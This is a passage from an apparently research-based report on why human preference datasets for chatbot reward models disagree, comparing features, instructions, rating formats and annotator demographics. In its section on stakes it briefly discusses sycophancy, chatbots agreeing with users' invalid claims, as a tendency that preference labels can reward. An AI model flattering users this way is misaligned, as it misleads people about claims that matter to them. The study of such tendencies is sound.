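PRISM and Community Alignment can measure very different preferences, even though annotators for both received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, responses to questions about abortion or religion differ mainly in whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, they differ in content, such as whether they mention the environment or social justice, or whether they suggest practical steps or a change of mindset. This is probably because PRISM's responses come from 21 models, while Community Alignment's come from one model that the researchers prompted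 for responses reflecting diverse values.

A reward model trained on PRISM therefore learns from many choices between answering and declining, but few between a practical answer and a spiritual one. It could do badly on Community Alignment because the responses there differ from those in its training data, even if both datasets' annotators would make the same choices.

### Which preferences keep their sign

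The features WIMHF learns from one dataset don't exactly match those it learns from another, so Movva and colleagues picked 12 general features to compare the datasets directly. They took 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets and had GPT-5-mini judge which response in each pair showed more of each feature. They then estimated the change in win rate as before, controlling for length, and left out features that appeared in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs.

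Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting did well across datasets. Preferences about tone were less consistent, and Reddit and LMArena users often disagreed with the annotators of HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly favored an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other listed feature. Reddit users favored answers that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, but Community Alignment's annotators tended to reject them.

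The features from the separate analyses give a sense of the sizes involved:

| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, practical answer | Community Alignment | +36 points |
| Prose instead of a list | Community Alignment | −48 |
| Headings, lists and bold text | LMArena | +19 |
| Informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
| Joke or one-liner instead of advice | Reddit | +3 |
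| Neutral, formal tone | PRISM | +9 |
| Refuses the user's request | LMArena | −31 |
| Goes along with a violent or illegal request | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Fulfills a harmful request | PKU-SafeRLHF | −34 |

The opposite preferences about refusals are much larger than Reddit's preference for jokes, so they probably matter more when a model trained on HH-RLHF contradicts LMArena's labels.

### Separating how often from how strongly

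Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, present a tool that makes a similar comparison with 40 traits chosen in advance. Gemini 2.5 Flash marks which response in each pair shows more of a trait, or that the trait doesn't distinguish them. The share of pairs with a marked difference is the trait's relevance. The tool then calculates

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

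where agreement is how often people chose the response with more of the trait, among the relevant pairs. Strength is positive if people tend to choose the trait and negative if they tend to reject it.

The researchers compared PRISM and a sample of LMArena votes with MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs that experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all labeled. The table converts their results back into agreement, with relevance in parentheses:

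| Trait | MultiPref | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 75% (47%) | 62% (71%) | 73% (20%) |
| More polite | 71% (34%) | 51% (42%) | 63% (58%) |
| More casual language | 60% (7%) | 60% (12%) | 35% (17%) |
| More humor | 73% (2%) | 69% (5%) | 42% (1%) |
| Less harmful information | 67% (6%) | 34% (6%) | 69% (12%) |
| Refuses to answer | 59% (5%) | 13% (7%) | 34% (16%) |

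LMArena users chose the refusal only 13% of the time, while PRISM's participants chose it 34% of the time. Refusals still have the same strength in both datasets, −0.05, because they distinguish the responses more than twice as often in PRISM. An investigator should therefore report both relevance and agreement, since a difference in relevance reflects which items a dataset contains, while a difference in agreement might reflect what people want.

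Low relevance also makes some of the reversals less reliable. Humor distinguishes the responses in only 1% of PRISM's roughly 8,000 conversations, so the 42% is based on about 80 pairs. The reversals on casual language and harmful information are better supported.

In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same items. The strength of the preference for longer answers ranged from 0.30 to 0.37 across samples of their labels, compared with 0.16 to 0.34 across the three datasets. Expertise therefore seems to matter less than the other differences between datasets, although two groups recruited for one project may be unusually similar.

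The principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI* show a similar contrast. A preference for responses that emphasize neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in LMArena. Still, PRISM's participants seem to like answers that engage with a question while remaining balanced. In Movva and colleagues' analysis, declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowered a response's win rate by 14 points, and asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8.

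### When a topic looks like a value

Movva and colleagues found that emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points in Community Alignment, one of the largest effects they found in that dataset. Taken at face value, this means the annotators were hostile to environmentalism. A team comparing this dataset with one where people favored green advice could easily conclude that the two groups had different values.

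That explanation fits poorly with the annotators' politics, since 75% described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. The examples suggest a simpler explanation, that the annotators may have cared about the environment and still wanted an answer to the question. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rejected response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the planet. When someone else wanted help building a first website, the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

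Other features in the same dataset support this reading. Avoiding an emphasis on community ties raised the win rate by 20 points, avoiding technology-based solutions raised it by 19, and avoiding a financial framing raised it by 14. Annotators probably preferred answers without these themes because a model asked for diverse values kept inserting them where they weren't needed. The annotators are unlikely to have opposed the environment, community, technology and money all at once, and one even praised a restaurant recommendation for mentioning local and sustainable ingredients.

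Values may still play some part, because the size of the effect varied with annotators' politics and country. The researchers also relied on reading examples, which doesn't measure how much of the 34 points comes from irrelevance. A better test would sort the prompts by whether sustainability was relevant and estimate the effect in each group. If annotators penalized sustainability only where it was off topic, a reward model that learned to penalize it everywhere would generalize badly, even though it had picked up a real pattern in its training data.

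LMArena users' dislike of refusals holds up better under the same scrutiny. Where the refusal feature was strongest, one response had usually refused a toxic request and the other had produced unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. Dislike of refusals can't be the only reason that toxic responses won, because avoiding sexual or intimate descriptions also lowered the win rate, by 14 points, even when the researchers controlled for the refusal feature. This effect didn't change when they removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused, about 9% of the data.

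The evidence isn't entirely consistent, because another LMArena feature, producing explicit content instead of refusing, changed the win rate by only 1 point. Users had also often asked for the content they chose, so they may have been rewarding responses for following their instructions. Still, because these preferences concern what users requested, they are more likely than the sustainability result to reflect a real difference in what people want.

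### When the same average hides opposite patterns

Two datasets can also look alike on a feature overall but differ within subsets of their items. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users when they shouldn't. They had Gemini 3 Flash rate responses from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

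| Dataset | All items | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| LMArena | +8.6 | +7.8 | +16.3 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

The overall preference for agreement is similar in HH-RLHF and LMArena, but as the stakes of the user's claim rise, it nearly disappears in HH-RLHF and doubles in LMArena. A model trained on HH-RLHF might match LMArena's labels reasonably well on everyday claims but poorly on those with serious consequences.

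The gap also depended on whether the user's claim was correct. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in LMArena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Much of the overall preference for agreement came from items where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. A dataset with more true claims can therefore reward agreement more often even if its annotators don't like flattery any more than other annotators do.

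The researchers suggest that the roles people played may explain part of the contrast. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request, while LMArena's users were usually asking on their own behalf. Someone with a real decision at stake would plausibly be more eager for reassurance than someone imagining one. But LMArena's items also had more invalid claims and more users who seemed closed to disagreement, and those users' choices tended to favor agreement more strongly. Language doesn't explain Community Alignment's small gap, because it was only 0.7 points among the English items.

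These results depend on judging which response is more agreeable, which is difficult. On a subset of pairs from HH-RLHF and LMArena, Gemini 3 Flash and two other language models made this judgment, and any two of them gave the same answer, counting ties, on only 54% to 61% of pairs. All three found a positive overall gap in every dataset, but the researchers repeated only that comparison, so the opposite effects of stakes would be worth checking with another judge.

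### What a reversed sign can mean

A feature can be rewarded in one dataset and penalized in another even if both groups of annotators have the same preferences. Suppose both groups choose the response with a joke 70% of the time when the prompt is lighthearted and 30% of the time when it is serious. If 80% of the prompts in the first dataset are lighthearted, the joke wins 62% of the time. If only 20% of the prompts in the second dataset are lighthearted, it wins 38% of the time.

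This is a form of the problem described earlier, in which a category hides differences between items and makes covariate shift look like concept shift. WIMHF can have this problem because it represents only the responses. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt's embedding didn't consistently improve their predictions, perhaps because a response often reveals what the user asked. But a feature's effect can vary between types of prompt even when the average prediction stays the same. Before treating a reversal as a disagreement, an investigator should estimate the feature's effect separately for comparable prompts in each dataset.

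Many refusals in PRISM concern opinions on religion or politics, while those in LMArena often concern sexual or violent requests. A person could dislike the first kind and approve of the second, so a single figure for "refuses to answer" combines two separate preferences.

Even on comparable prompts, a feature's weight is a correlation, so annotators may have been responding to something else that tends to accompany the feature. For example, structured formatting tends to appear in the responses that Gemini judges more factually correct. The rewriting test described earlier can show whether formatting itself matters. WIMHF tests features one at a time, so overlapping features such as refusals and cautious phrasing can each be given weight for the same choices. Several quite different constitutions can also explain one dataset equally well.

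How much a feature affects ratings may also differ from how much people say they value it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the priorities 1,396 PRISM participants stated in a survey with their ratings of 29,347 responses. People who gave more priority to a quality favored chatbots that other participants saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on text measurements designed to capture it. Features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, predicted ratings at least as well as those measurements.

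Two groups could therefore both want informative answers and still reward different features, if one sees a long list as thorough and the other sees it as padding. They could also reward the same feature for different reasons. Requests about specific features were more revealing. When a participant's written feedback asked for brevity, length counted for less in that person's scores, even if the request came from an earlier conversation. Chen and colleagues conclude that broad priorities are a poor guide to the concrete features people reward, and the same caution seems warranted when inferring values from features.

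The language models that label the features also make errors. Findeis and colleagues compared Gemini's trait labels with labels from two of the paper's authors on 101 comparisons. When both the humans and Gemini marked a trait as relevant, they picked the same response 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. In a separate test comparing chatbots with GPT-4o, GPT-5.1's strength for casual language was 0.63 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did the labeling and 0.03 when Gemini did. Casual language is one of the traits that reverse between LMArena and PRISM, and its strength differs by only 0.08 between the two datasets. Labeling them with a second model from another company could show whether that reversal depends on how Gemini labels casual language.

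The investigator can also compare how strongly the preference model favors each feature with how strongly the source labels favor it on the same held-out items. If the source annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time and the model gives it an average probability of 75%, the model has exaggerated their preference. The comparison should use the model's probabilities, because always taking the likelier response will make the model appear to exaggerate even if its probabilities are right. If the model matches the source labels on a feature whose preference reverses in the target dataset, it becomes more likely that the labels themselves differ, provided the prompts are comparable.

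These comparisons can show a preference for or against a feature only if the paired responses differ in it. Responses differ in their use of bold and italic text in 60% of LMArena pairs but only 2% of PRISM pairs, so PRISM contains little evidence about whether its participants like bold text. To test whether the two groups disagree about such a feature, an investigator has to write pairs of responses that differ in it and show them to both groups.

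## How instructions and rating formats change the labels

Showing the same pairs to two groups reveals a difference in preferences only if both groups answer the same question. Annotators for HH-RLHF, HelpSteer and LMArena answered different questions, so one person could answer all of them honestly and still produce conflicting labels.

### What annotators had to do

In HH-RLHF's helpfulness task, Bai and colleagues told workers to choose the "more helpful and honest" response. Longer instructions added that the AI should never condone obviously illegal behavior and should "politely refuse" highly inappropriate requests, so the definition of helpfulness included a rule about refusals. In the harmlessness task, red-teamers chose the more harmful response, so the preferred response in training is the one they did not choose.

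*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave annotators much more detailed guidelines. Annotators score each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and a 4 means it fully matches the spirit of the request. Safety is a separate pass-or-fail question, and one curse word is enough to fail. Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 learn to predict five scores, none of which is safety. In the newer HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues added "unwarranted refusal" to the errors annotators can tick.

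LMArena, now called Arena, leaves the criterion to the voter. Its *How It Works* page tells visitors to decide "which answer best fits your needs," and its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* tells them to vote for the response they prefer.

Suppose one person, whose values stay the same, judges the mailbox request in all of these settings. They think the explanation answers the question well but could also help a thief. On LMArena they vote for the explanation out of curiosity. In HH-RLHF's helpfulness task they follow the instructions and choose the refusal. As a red-teamer they pick the explanation as more harmful, which counts in the refusal's favor. On HelpSteer2 they give the explanation the higher helpfulness score but fail it on safety. Two of the four labels favor the explanation and two favor the refusal.

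Instructions can also vary within a dataset. Partway through the HH-RLHF project, Anthropic sent its roughly 30 regular workers a message suggesting that they treat factual errors as harmful. These workers may therefore have used "harmful" more broadly than the occasional workers, who mostly did red-teaming.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of labeling subjective material. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one view set out in the dataset makers' guidelines. A researcher studying what people find hateful would want descriptive labels, and a social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy would want prescriptive ones.

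The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive group's question using only a short definition.

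Average agreement was 73.9% in the descriptive group, 93.7% in the prescriptive group and 72.5% in the control group. Corrected for chance, the figures are 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement. The bounds given earlier put the noise ceiling between 74% and 87% for the descriptive labels and between 94% and 97% for the prescriptive ones. Detailed guidelines therefore raised the ceiling by at least 6 points, on the same posts and with randomly assigned annotators.

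In the control group, a question that sounded objective and a short definition left people about as divided as asking for their opinions did. This group is probably the best guide to HH-RLHF, because Anthropic mostly left the criteria to its workers. The rules Anthropic did give had limited effect. The company told workers that lying isn't helpful, but they still often chose responses with web links that didn't work. Röttger and colleagues consider this kind of mixture undesirable because the labels are neither a proper survey of opinions nor a consistent application of one rule.

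LMArena is descriptive, while HelpSteer2 is largely prescriptive. In one example from HelpSteer2's guidelines, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, and a full sentence with the same content gets 3. Annotators are supposed to score this way even if they find one-word answers curt. If LMArena voters preferred the full sentence, they would be disagreeing with NVIDIA's rule, but perhaps not with the personal preferences of NVIDIA's annotators.

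Guidelines never cover everything, so some prescriptive labels still depend on personal judgment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they record it for every label. With that record, an investigator could set aside the labels based on a rule that the other dataset's guidelines lacked, and compare the rest.

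The effect of guidelines is hard to measure in a working project. Agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified difficult cases, such as how to score a response to an unclear prompt. But they also kept only the three most similar annotations of each response, and their contractor removed annotators who often disagreed with others. In the end, about half of all annotations were removed. Clearer guidelines probably helped, but discarding dissenting labels raises agreement by itself.

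### Changing only the screens

Even the layout of a task can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American annotators to five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. All five versions used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, and three annotators labeled each tweet in each version.

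| Version | Judged offensive | Judged hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

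Each column varies by about 7 points, and because annotators were randomly assigned, differences between them are unlikely to explain this. When people judged a whole batch for one quality and then again for the other, they gave fewer positive labels for whichever quality came second. The researchers suspect that fatigue made the second pass less reliable. The single screen needed the fewest clicks and produced the fewest positive labels of both kinds, perhaps because people stopped after ticking one box. Preference projects differ in similar ways, since HelpSteer2's annotators score several qualities of each response and an LMArena visitor clicks once.

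Kern and colleagues also trained a small language model on the labels from each version. The models did no better on labels from their own version than on those from the others, so a grid of training and test datasets like those described earlier wouldn't have revealed the effect. But the models' predictions differed. On offensive language, predictions from the model trained on single-screen labels had an agreement of 0.68 to 0.75 with those from the other four models, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among those four.

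If each tweet has one right label, the effect of the layout is a form of noise. Kern and colleagues call the effect "researcher-induced concept drift" if the labels from every version are equally valid. In the terms used here, that is concept shift between groups from the same population. The effect on preference labels could be larger or smaller, because tweets differ from chatbot responses.

### Ratings against rankings

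Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two common formats. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then turned the ratings into choices by treating the higher-rated response as the winner. For 500 pairs, the results were:

| Result | Share of pairs |
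|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Almost 60% of the pairs got different results across formats. Three-quarters of those mismatches involve a tie, and different people worked in each format, so the figure doesn't show that people contradict themselves more often than not.

Noise could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Within the ranking task, Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side said "equal." Scored the same way, ratings and rankings agree 63.1% of the time. By this measure, changing the format made no more difference than asking one more person in the same format. The comparison probably understates the format's effect, because one worker's vote is noisier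 than the combined judgments compared across formats.

Bansal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge about 42,000 pairs in both formats. Its results differed between formats on 58% of the pairs, which a change of annotators can't explain, but it picked opposite winners on only 8.9%.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) is better evidence about people. The same annotators scored both responses and then said which was better and by how much. The gap in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. When the scores were tied, annotators favored one response in 45.5% of cases. The agreement between scores and choices may be inflated, because people who have just scored two responses may want their choice to match, and because the researchers had already removed the tenth of tasks on which annotators disagreed most. Even so, the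 same people seem to reverse themselves between scoring and choosing much less often than the 60% figure suggests. More often, they have a small preference that shows up in a direct comparison but not on a five-point scale.

Datasets also differ in how they handle near ties. LMArena visitors can vote for a tie. Wang and colleagues made annotators choose a response unless neither was valid, then dropped the 22% of items whose combined preference was zero. Anthropic left out comparisons in which the worker chose the weakest available preference. Anyone testing a model on two of these datasets should remove near ties from both or from neither, since otherwise one test will be harder.

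The format of an evaluation can change which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small chatbot. When people compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the rankings-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained model by 5.3. When people rated each response separately, the gains were similar, at 4.3 points for the rankings-trained model and 5.0 for the ratings-trained model.

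### Disagreement under the same instructions

Annotators still disagree when they share a format and instructions. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Three of the researchers then used small samples from each dataset to work out why annotators disagreed.

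| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
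| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. They are also rough, because the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (0.58 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), and with about 100 examples from a dataset, a 20% share could be off by 8 points.

Length is the biggest source of disagreement in both datasets, so one guideline on answer length could change many labels even if no one's moral views changed. The difference in safety refusals probably comes from the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, whereas over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

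Standard reward models' scores don't identify these divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between a model's scores for two responses indicates that people disagree about them. For Bradley–Terry models, the AUC was 0.44 to 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice didn't help. A large score gap is therefore poor evidence that the source annotators agreed.

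A model that predicts both an average score and a spread for each response was better at detecting divided pairs. It treats a pair as divided if the averages are close and the spreads are wide. Its AUC was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, so it still misses many divided pairs. It predicted individual choices as accurately as the standard models.

Language models used as judges have the same weakness. One named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When annotators were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, it chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Using such a judge to settle a dispute about refusals adds the judge's own bias.

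### When "helpful" means different things

Identical instructions can also mean different things to different people. Psychologists call the quality they want to measure a construct, and the question they use to measure it an indicator. A question has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the quality are equally likely to give each answer, whatever group they belong to. Without invariance, comparing the groups' answers is misleading.

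Ghafouri and colleagues describe three readings of "helpful", which are informative, emotionally supportive and actionable. If a user writes that they have failed their driving test for the third time, one response might explain the most common reasons for failing, another might console them, and a third might give a practice plan for the next month. Three annotators could each choose a different response as the most helpful, and each would be right in their own sense of the word.

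The consistency checks described earlier won't reveal this, because each person has a stable preference and the label doesn't show what that preference is for.

In its instructions, Anthropic told workers that helping with a difficult personal situation might involve empathy, while a practical request called for a concise answer. LMArena gives its voters no such advice, so a difference between the two datasets on emotional prompts could come from this passage.

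Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools, including interviews and tests for differential item functioning. These tests look for items that two groups answer differently even when their members have the same overall tendency. With preference data, a test could work like this:

1. Have both groups judge the same items under the same instructions. For example, use 21 requests, each with a refusal and an explanation.
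2. To test the mailbox item, count how many refusals each annotator chose on the other 20.
3. Sort annotators from both groups into bands with similar counts.
4. Within each band, compare how often the two groups chose the refusal on the mailbox item.
5. Combine the bands into one figure and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.
6. Repeat for every item. Then remove the items that stand out from the counts used for matching, and run the test again.

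Here is an invented result for the mailbox item:

| Refusals on the other 20 items | Source annotators choosing the refusal | Target annotators choosing the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| 7–13 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| 14–20 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| All | 72 of 100 (72%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

A standard way to combine the bands is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio:

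odds ratio = Σ(a · d / n) / Σ(b · c / n)

In each band, a and b are the numbers of source annotators who chose the refusal and the explanation, c and d are the corresponding numbers for target annotators, and n is the total. A ratio of 1 means the groups respond alike once matched. Here it is about 2.4, compared with 4.8 without the bands. Part of the 37-point gap therefore reflects a general difference in how readily the groups favor refusals, which may well be a difference in values. The rest is specific to the mailbox item. Perhaps one group pictures a thief and the other pictures someone collecting mail for a neighbor who is away.

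The test identifies unusual items, but not why they are unusual. A group might read the request differently, or it might particularly object to tampering with mail. With 21 items and the usual 5% threshold, about one will stand out by chance. Counts based on few items are also noisy, so the matching is imperfect and can leave a difference between groups that looks specific to an item.

The test can also miss the problem entirely if one group reads "helpful" as "supportive" on every item, because the difference then affects the overall counts too, and matching people on those counts hides it. One remedy is to match people on items where every reading leads to the same choice, such as a kind, accurate and practical reply against one that is none of these. Another is to ask annotators what they took the word to mean. All of this requires many people to judge the same items, as in PluriHarms,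 where 100 people rated the same 150 prompts. HH-RLHF and LMArena don't have this structure.

### When a different reading is a difference in values

Misunderstanding a word and disagreeing about values aren't always separate. Ghafouri and colleagues treat different readings of "helpful" as a fault in the question, but they also say people weigh the parts of helpfulness according to their values. Someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they think comforting a distressed person matters more than informing them. Similarly, one person may count mockery of a religion as harmful while another counts only injury or loss, and neither has misread the instructions.

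To separate the two, an investigator could define the criterion and ask again, for example by telling both groups to choose the response with more accurate and relevant information, whatever its tone. If their choices still differ, different readings of "helpful" weren't the whole cause. If their choices now match, the original difference probably came from the criterion, but it could still involve values. Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive group, for example, agreed on nearly all the posts while applying rules they may not have believed in.

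The investigator therefore also has to ask which definition people think a chatbot should follow. Annotators who say they had misunderstood and are happy with either definition had no value disagreement, while those who understand the new definition and object to it disagree about what chatbots owe their users. In the second case, rewriting the instructions would make the labels agree, but only because the dataset's makers had chosen one side's definition.

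## How far annotator populations differ

Even if two datasets gave their annotators the same instructions and everyone read them the same way, the labels could differ because different people did the judging. Zhang and colleagues at Meta note that only 28 workers produced most of HH-RLHF's labels. LMArena's voters are whoever visits the site, and Community Alignment's annotators live in five countries. Blaming a mismatch on these differences requires evidence that such groups choose differently when they judge the same things.

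### Who judged, and whether they judged the same items

Most studies of annotators' backgrounds ask whether a text is offensive or unsafe, not which chatbot response people prefer. For an early study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked Americans to rate how toxic online posts were. More conservative participants were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Because these effects run in opposite directions, averaging over both kinds of post could have hidden them.

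Three other early studies had several people judge each item. For POPQUORN (2023), Pei and Jurgens recruited about 1,500 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. Black annotators tended to find the same comments more offensive than other annotators did. In one part of DICES (2023), over a hundred raters each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, so researchers can compare any two groups on identical items. D3CODE (2024), which covers over 4,000 annotators in 21 countries, found substantial regional differences in what people consider offensive and linked them to the annotators' moral values.

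PRISM (2024) also has participants from many countries, but each judged only responses to their own prompts, so a difference in ratings between countries may only mean that people asked different questions.

### How much of the variation belongs to groups

A statistically significant difference between groups can still be small next to the differences between items or between individuals. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) compared these sources of variation using 6,920 English and Spanish tweets. Six annotators labeled each tweet as sexist or not, and about 650 annotators remained after the researchers removed rare demographic groups. Their model includes a separate effect for each tweet and each annotator on the odds of a "sexist" label, in addition to the effects of gender, age, ethnicity, education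 and region.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 79% |
| Individual annotators | 5.54 | 13% |
| Language | 0.30 | 1% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 8% |

Tweets account for most of the variation, and individual annotators are a distant second. The 8% that remains after tweets, annotators and language is entirely the logistic model's residual variance, which is always π²/3, or about 3.29. The paper's summary attributes this 8% to demographics, but demographic effects are in a separate part of the model, so the 8% doesn't measure them.

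The evidence for those effects is mixed. In a model that treated all labels as independent, women were slightly but significantly more likely to call a tweet sexist. When the researchers allowed for differences between tweets and between annotators, neither gender nor age had a significant effect. In 2022, Biester and colleagues had also found no significant gender differences across several language tasks.

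Ethnicity, education and region did have effects. The odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators, but only 0.06 times as high for annotators living in Africa as for those living in Europe. Together, these ratios give a Black annotator in Africa about a third of the odds of a White annotator in Europe. Knowing how many of a dataset's annotators are Black would therefore be little help in predicting its labels without also knowing where they live.

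Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found little difference between groups of raters. They had 550 people, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, choose between two courses of action in 2,262 dilemmas, with ten people judging each dilemma. In one, the choice was whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit this to a panicked team. In dilemmas about empathy, raters from England, raters from the United States and raters from elsewhere each chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Across all the traits studied, the largest gap between sizable groups was 6 points, between raters aged 18–34 and those aged 45–54.

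These rates are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so differences in opposite directions could cancel out. Comparing the groups within each kind of dilemma would be a better test.

Group membership can matter a great deal for a preference dataset even when it explains little of the variance in annotators' choices. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group would choose the refusal in the mailbox example. Group membership then explains only 4% of the variance, and knowing a person's group is enough to predict their choice only 60% of the time. Yet the two groups have opposite majorities. If the same split held on every item, a model that always predicted the first group's majority choice would contradict every majority label from the second.

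### What a group average reveals about a person

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from the averages of their groups. In 1950, the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed that US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than native-born people. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

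Annotator groups in the sexism study overlap even though their averages differ. An odds ratio of 5.5 is a difference of 1.7 on the model's log-odds scale, while annotators with the same demographic profile vary with a standard deviation of about 2.35. Under the model's assumptions, in about 70% of random pairs of a Black and a White annotator with otherwise identical profiles, the Black annotator is more inclined to call tweets sexist. Guessing an individual's labels from ethnicity would therefore often be wrong.

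Two groups can have the same average rating but different opinions. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example from the POPQUORN data, in which four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a comment about laws on women's bodies. On a scale from 0 to 1, two men gave it 0.25 and two gave it 0.5. Two women gave it 0, one gave it 0.5 and one gave it 1. Both groups average 0.375, but the women disagreed with each other far more than the men did. Eight raters are too few to draw conclusions about men and women in general.

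*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) tests whether demographics improve predictions of an individual's labels when the model is already given the annotator's identity. Adding layers for demographic groups to a model that had separate layers for individual annotators didn't significantly improve its predictions of who would call a comment toxic.

In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models on five labeling tasks and found that including demographic profiles improved predictions. But they concluded that the models had mostly learned the habits of particular annotators. A detailed profile can identify a single person. If a dataset has only one Asian man over 45 with a doctorate, a model can learn his habits from his profile without learning anything about Asian men in general. Occhipinti and colleagues cite this work as evidence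 that a person's past labels predict their judgments better than demographics do.

Groups may still differ on average, and that is enough to make two datasets' labels differ. But an investigator can't work out from the source annotators' demographics alone how they would have labeled the target dataset's items.

It also seems unsafe to have a language model stand in for missing annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the ratings of 23 models with those of real demographic groups on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without a demographic profile in the prompt, the models best matched White, college-educated annotators. Telling the instruction-tuned models to answer as a member of a group tended to move their ratings closer to the real ones for majority groups and further away for minority groups, especially on offensiveness. Mohammadi and colleagues also got inconsistent results.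 On Spanish tweets, adding profiles lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 64% to 58% but raised GPT-4o's from 75% to 77%. An investigator who relied on simulated annotators could mistake the model's errors for a disagreement between groups.

### Differences within and between countries

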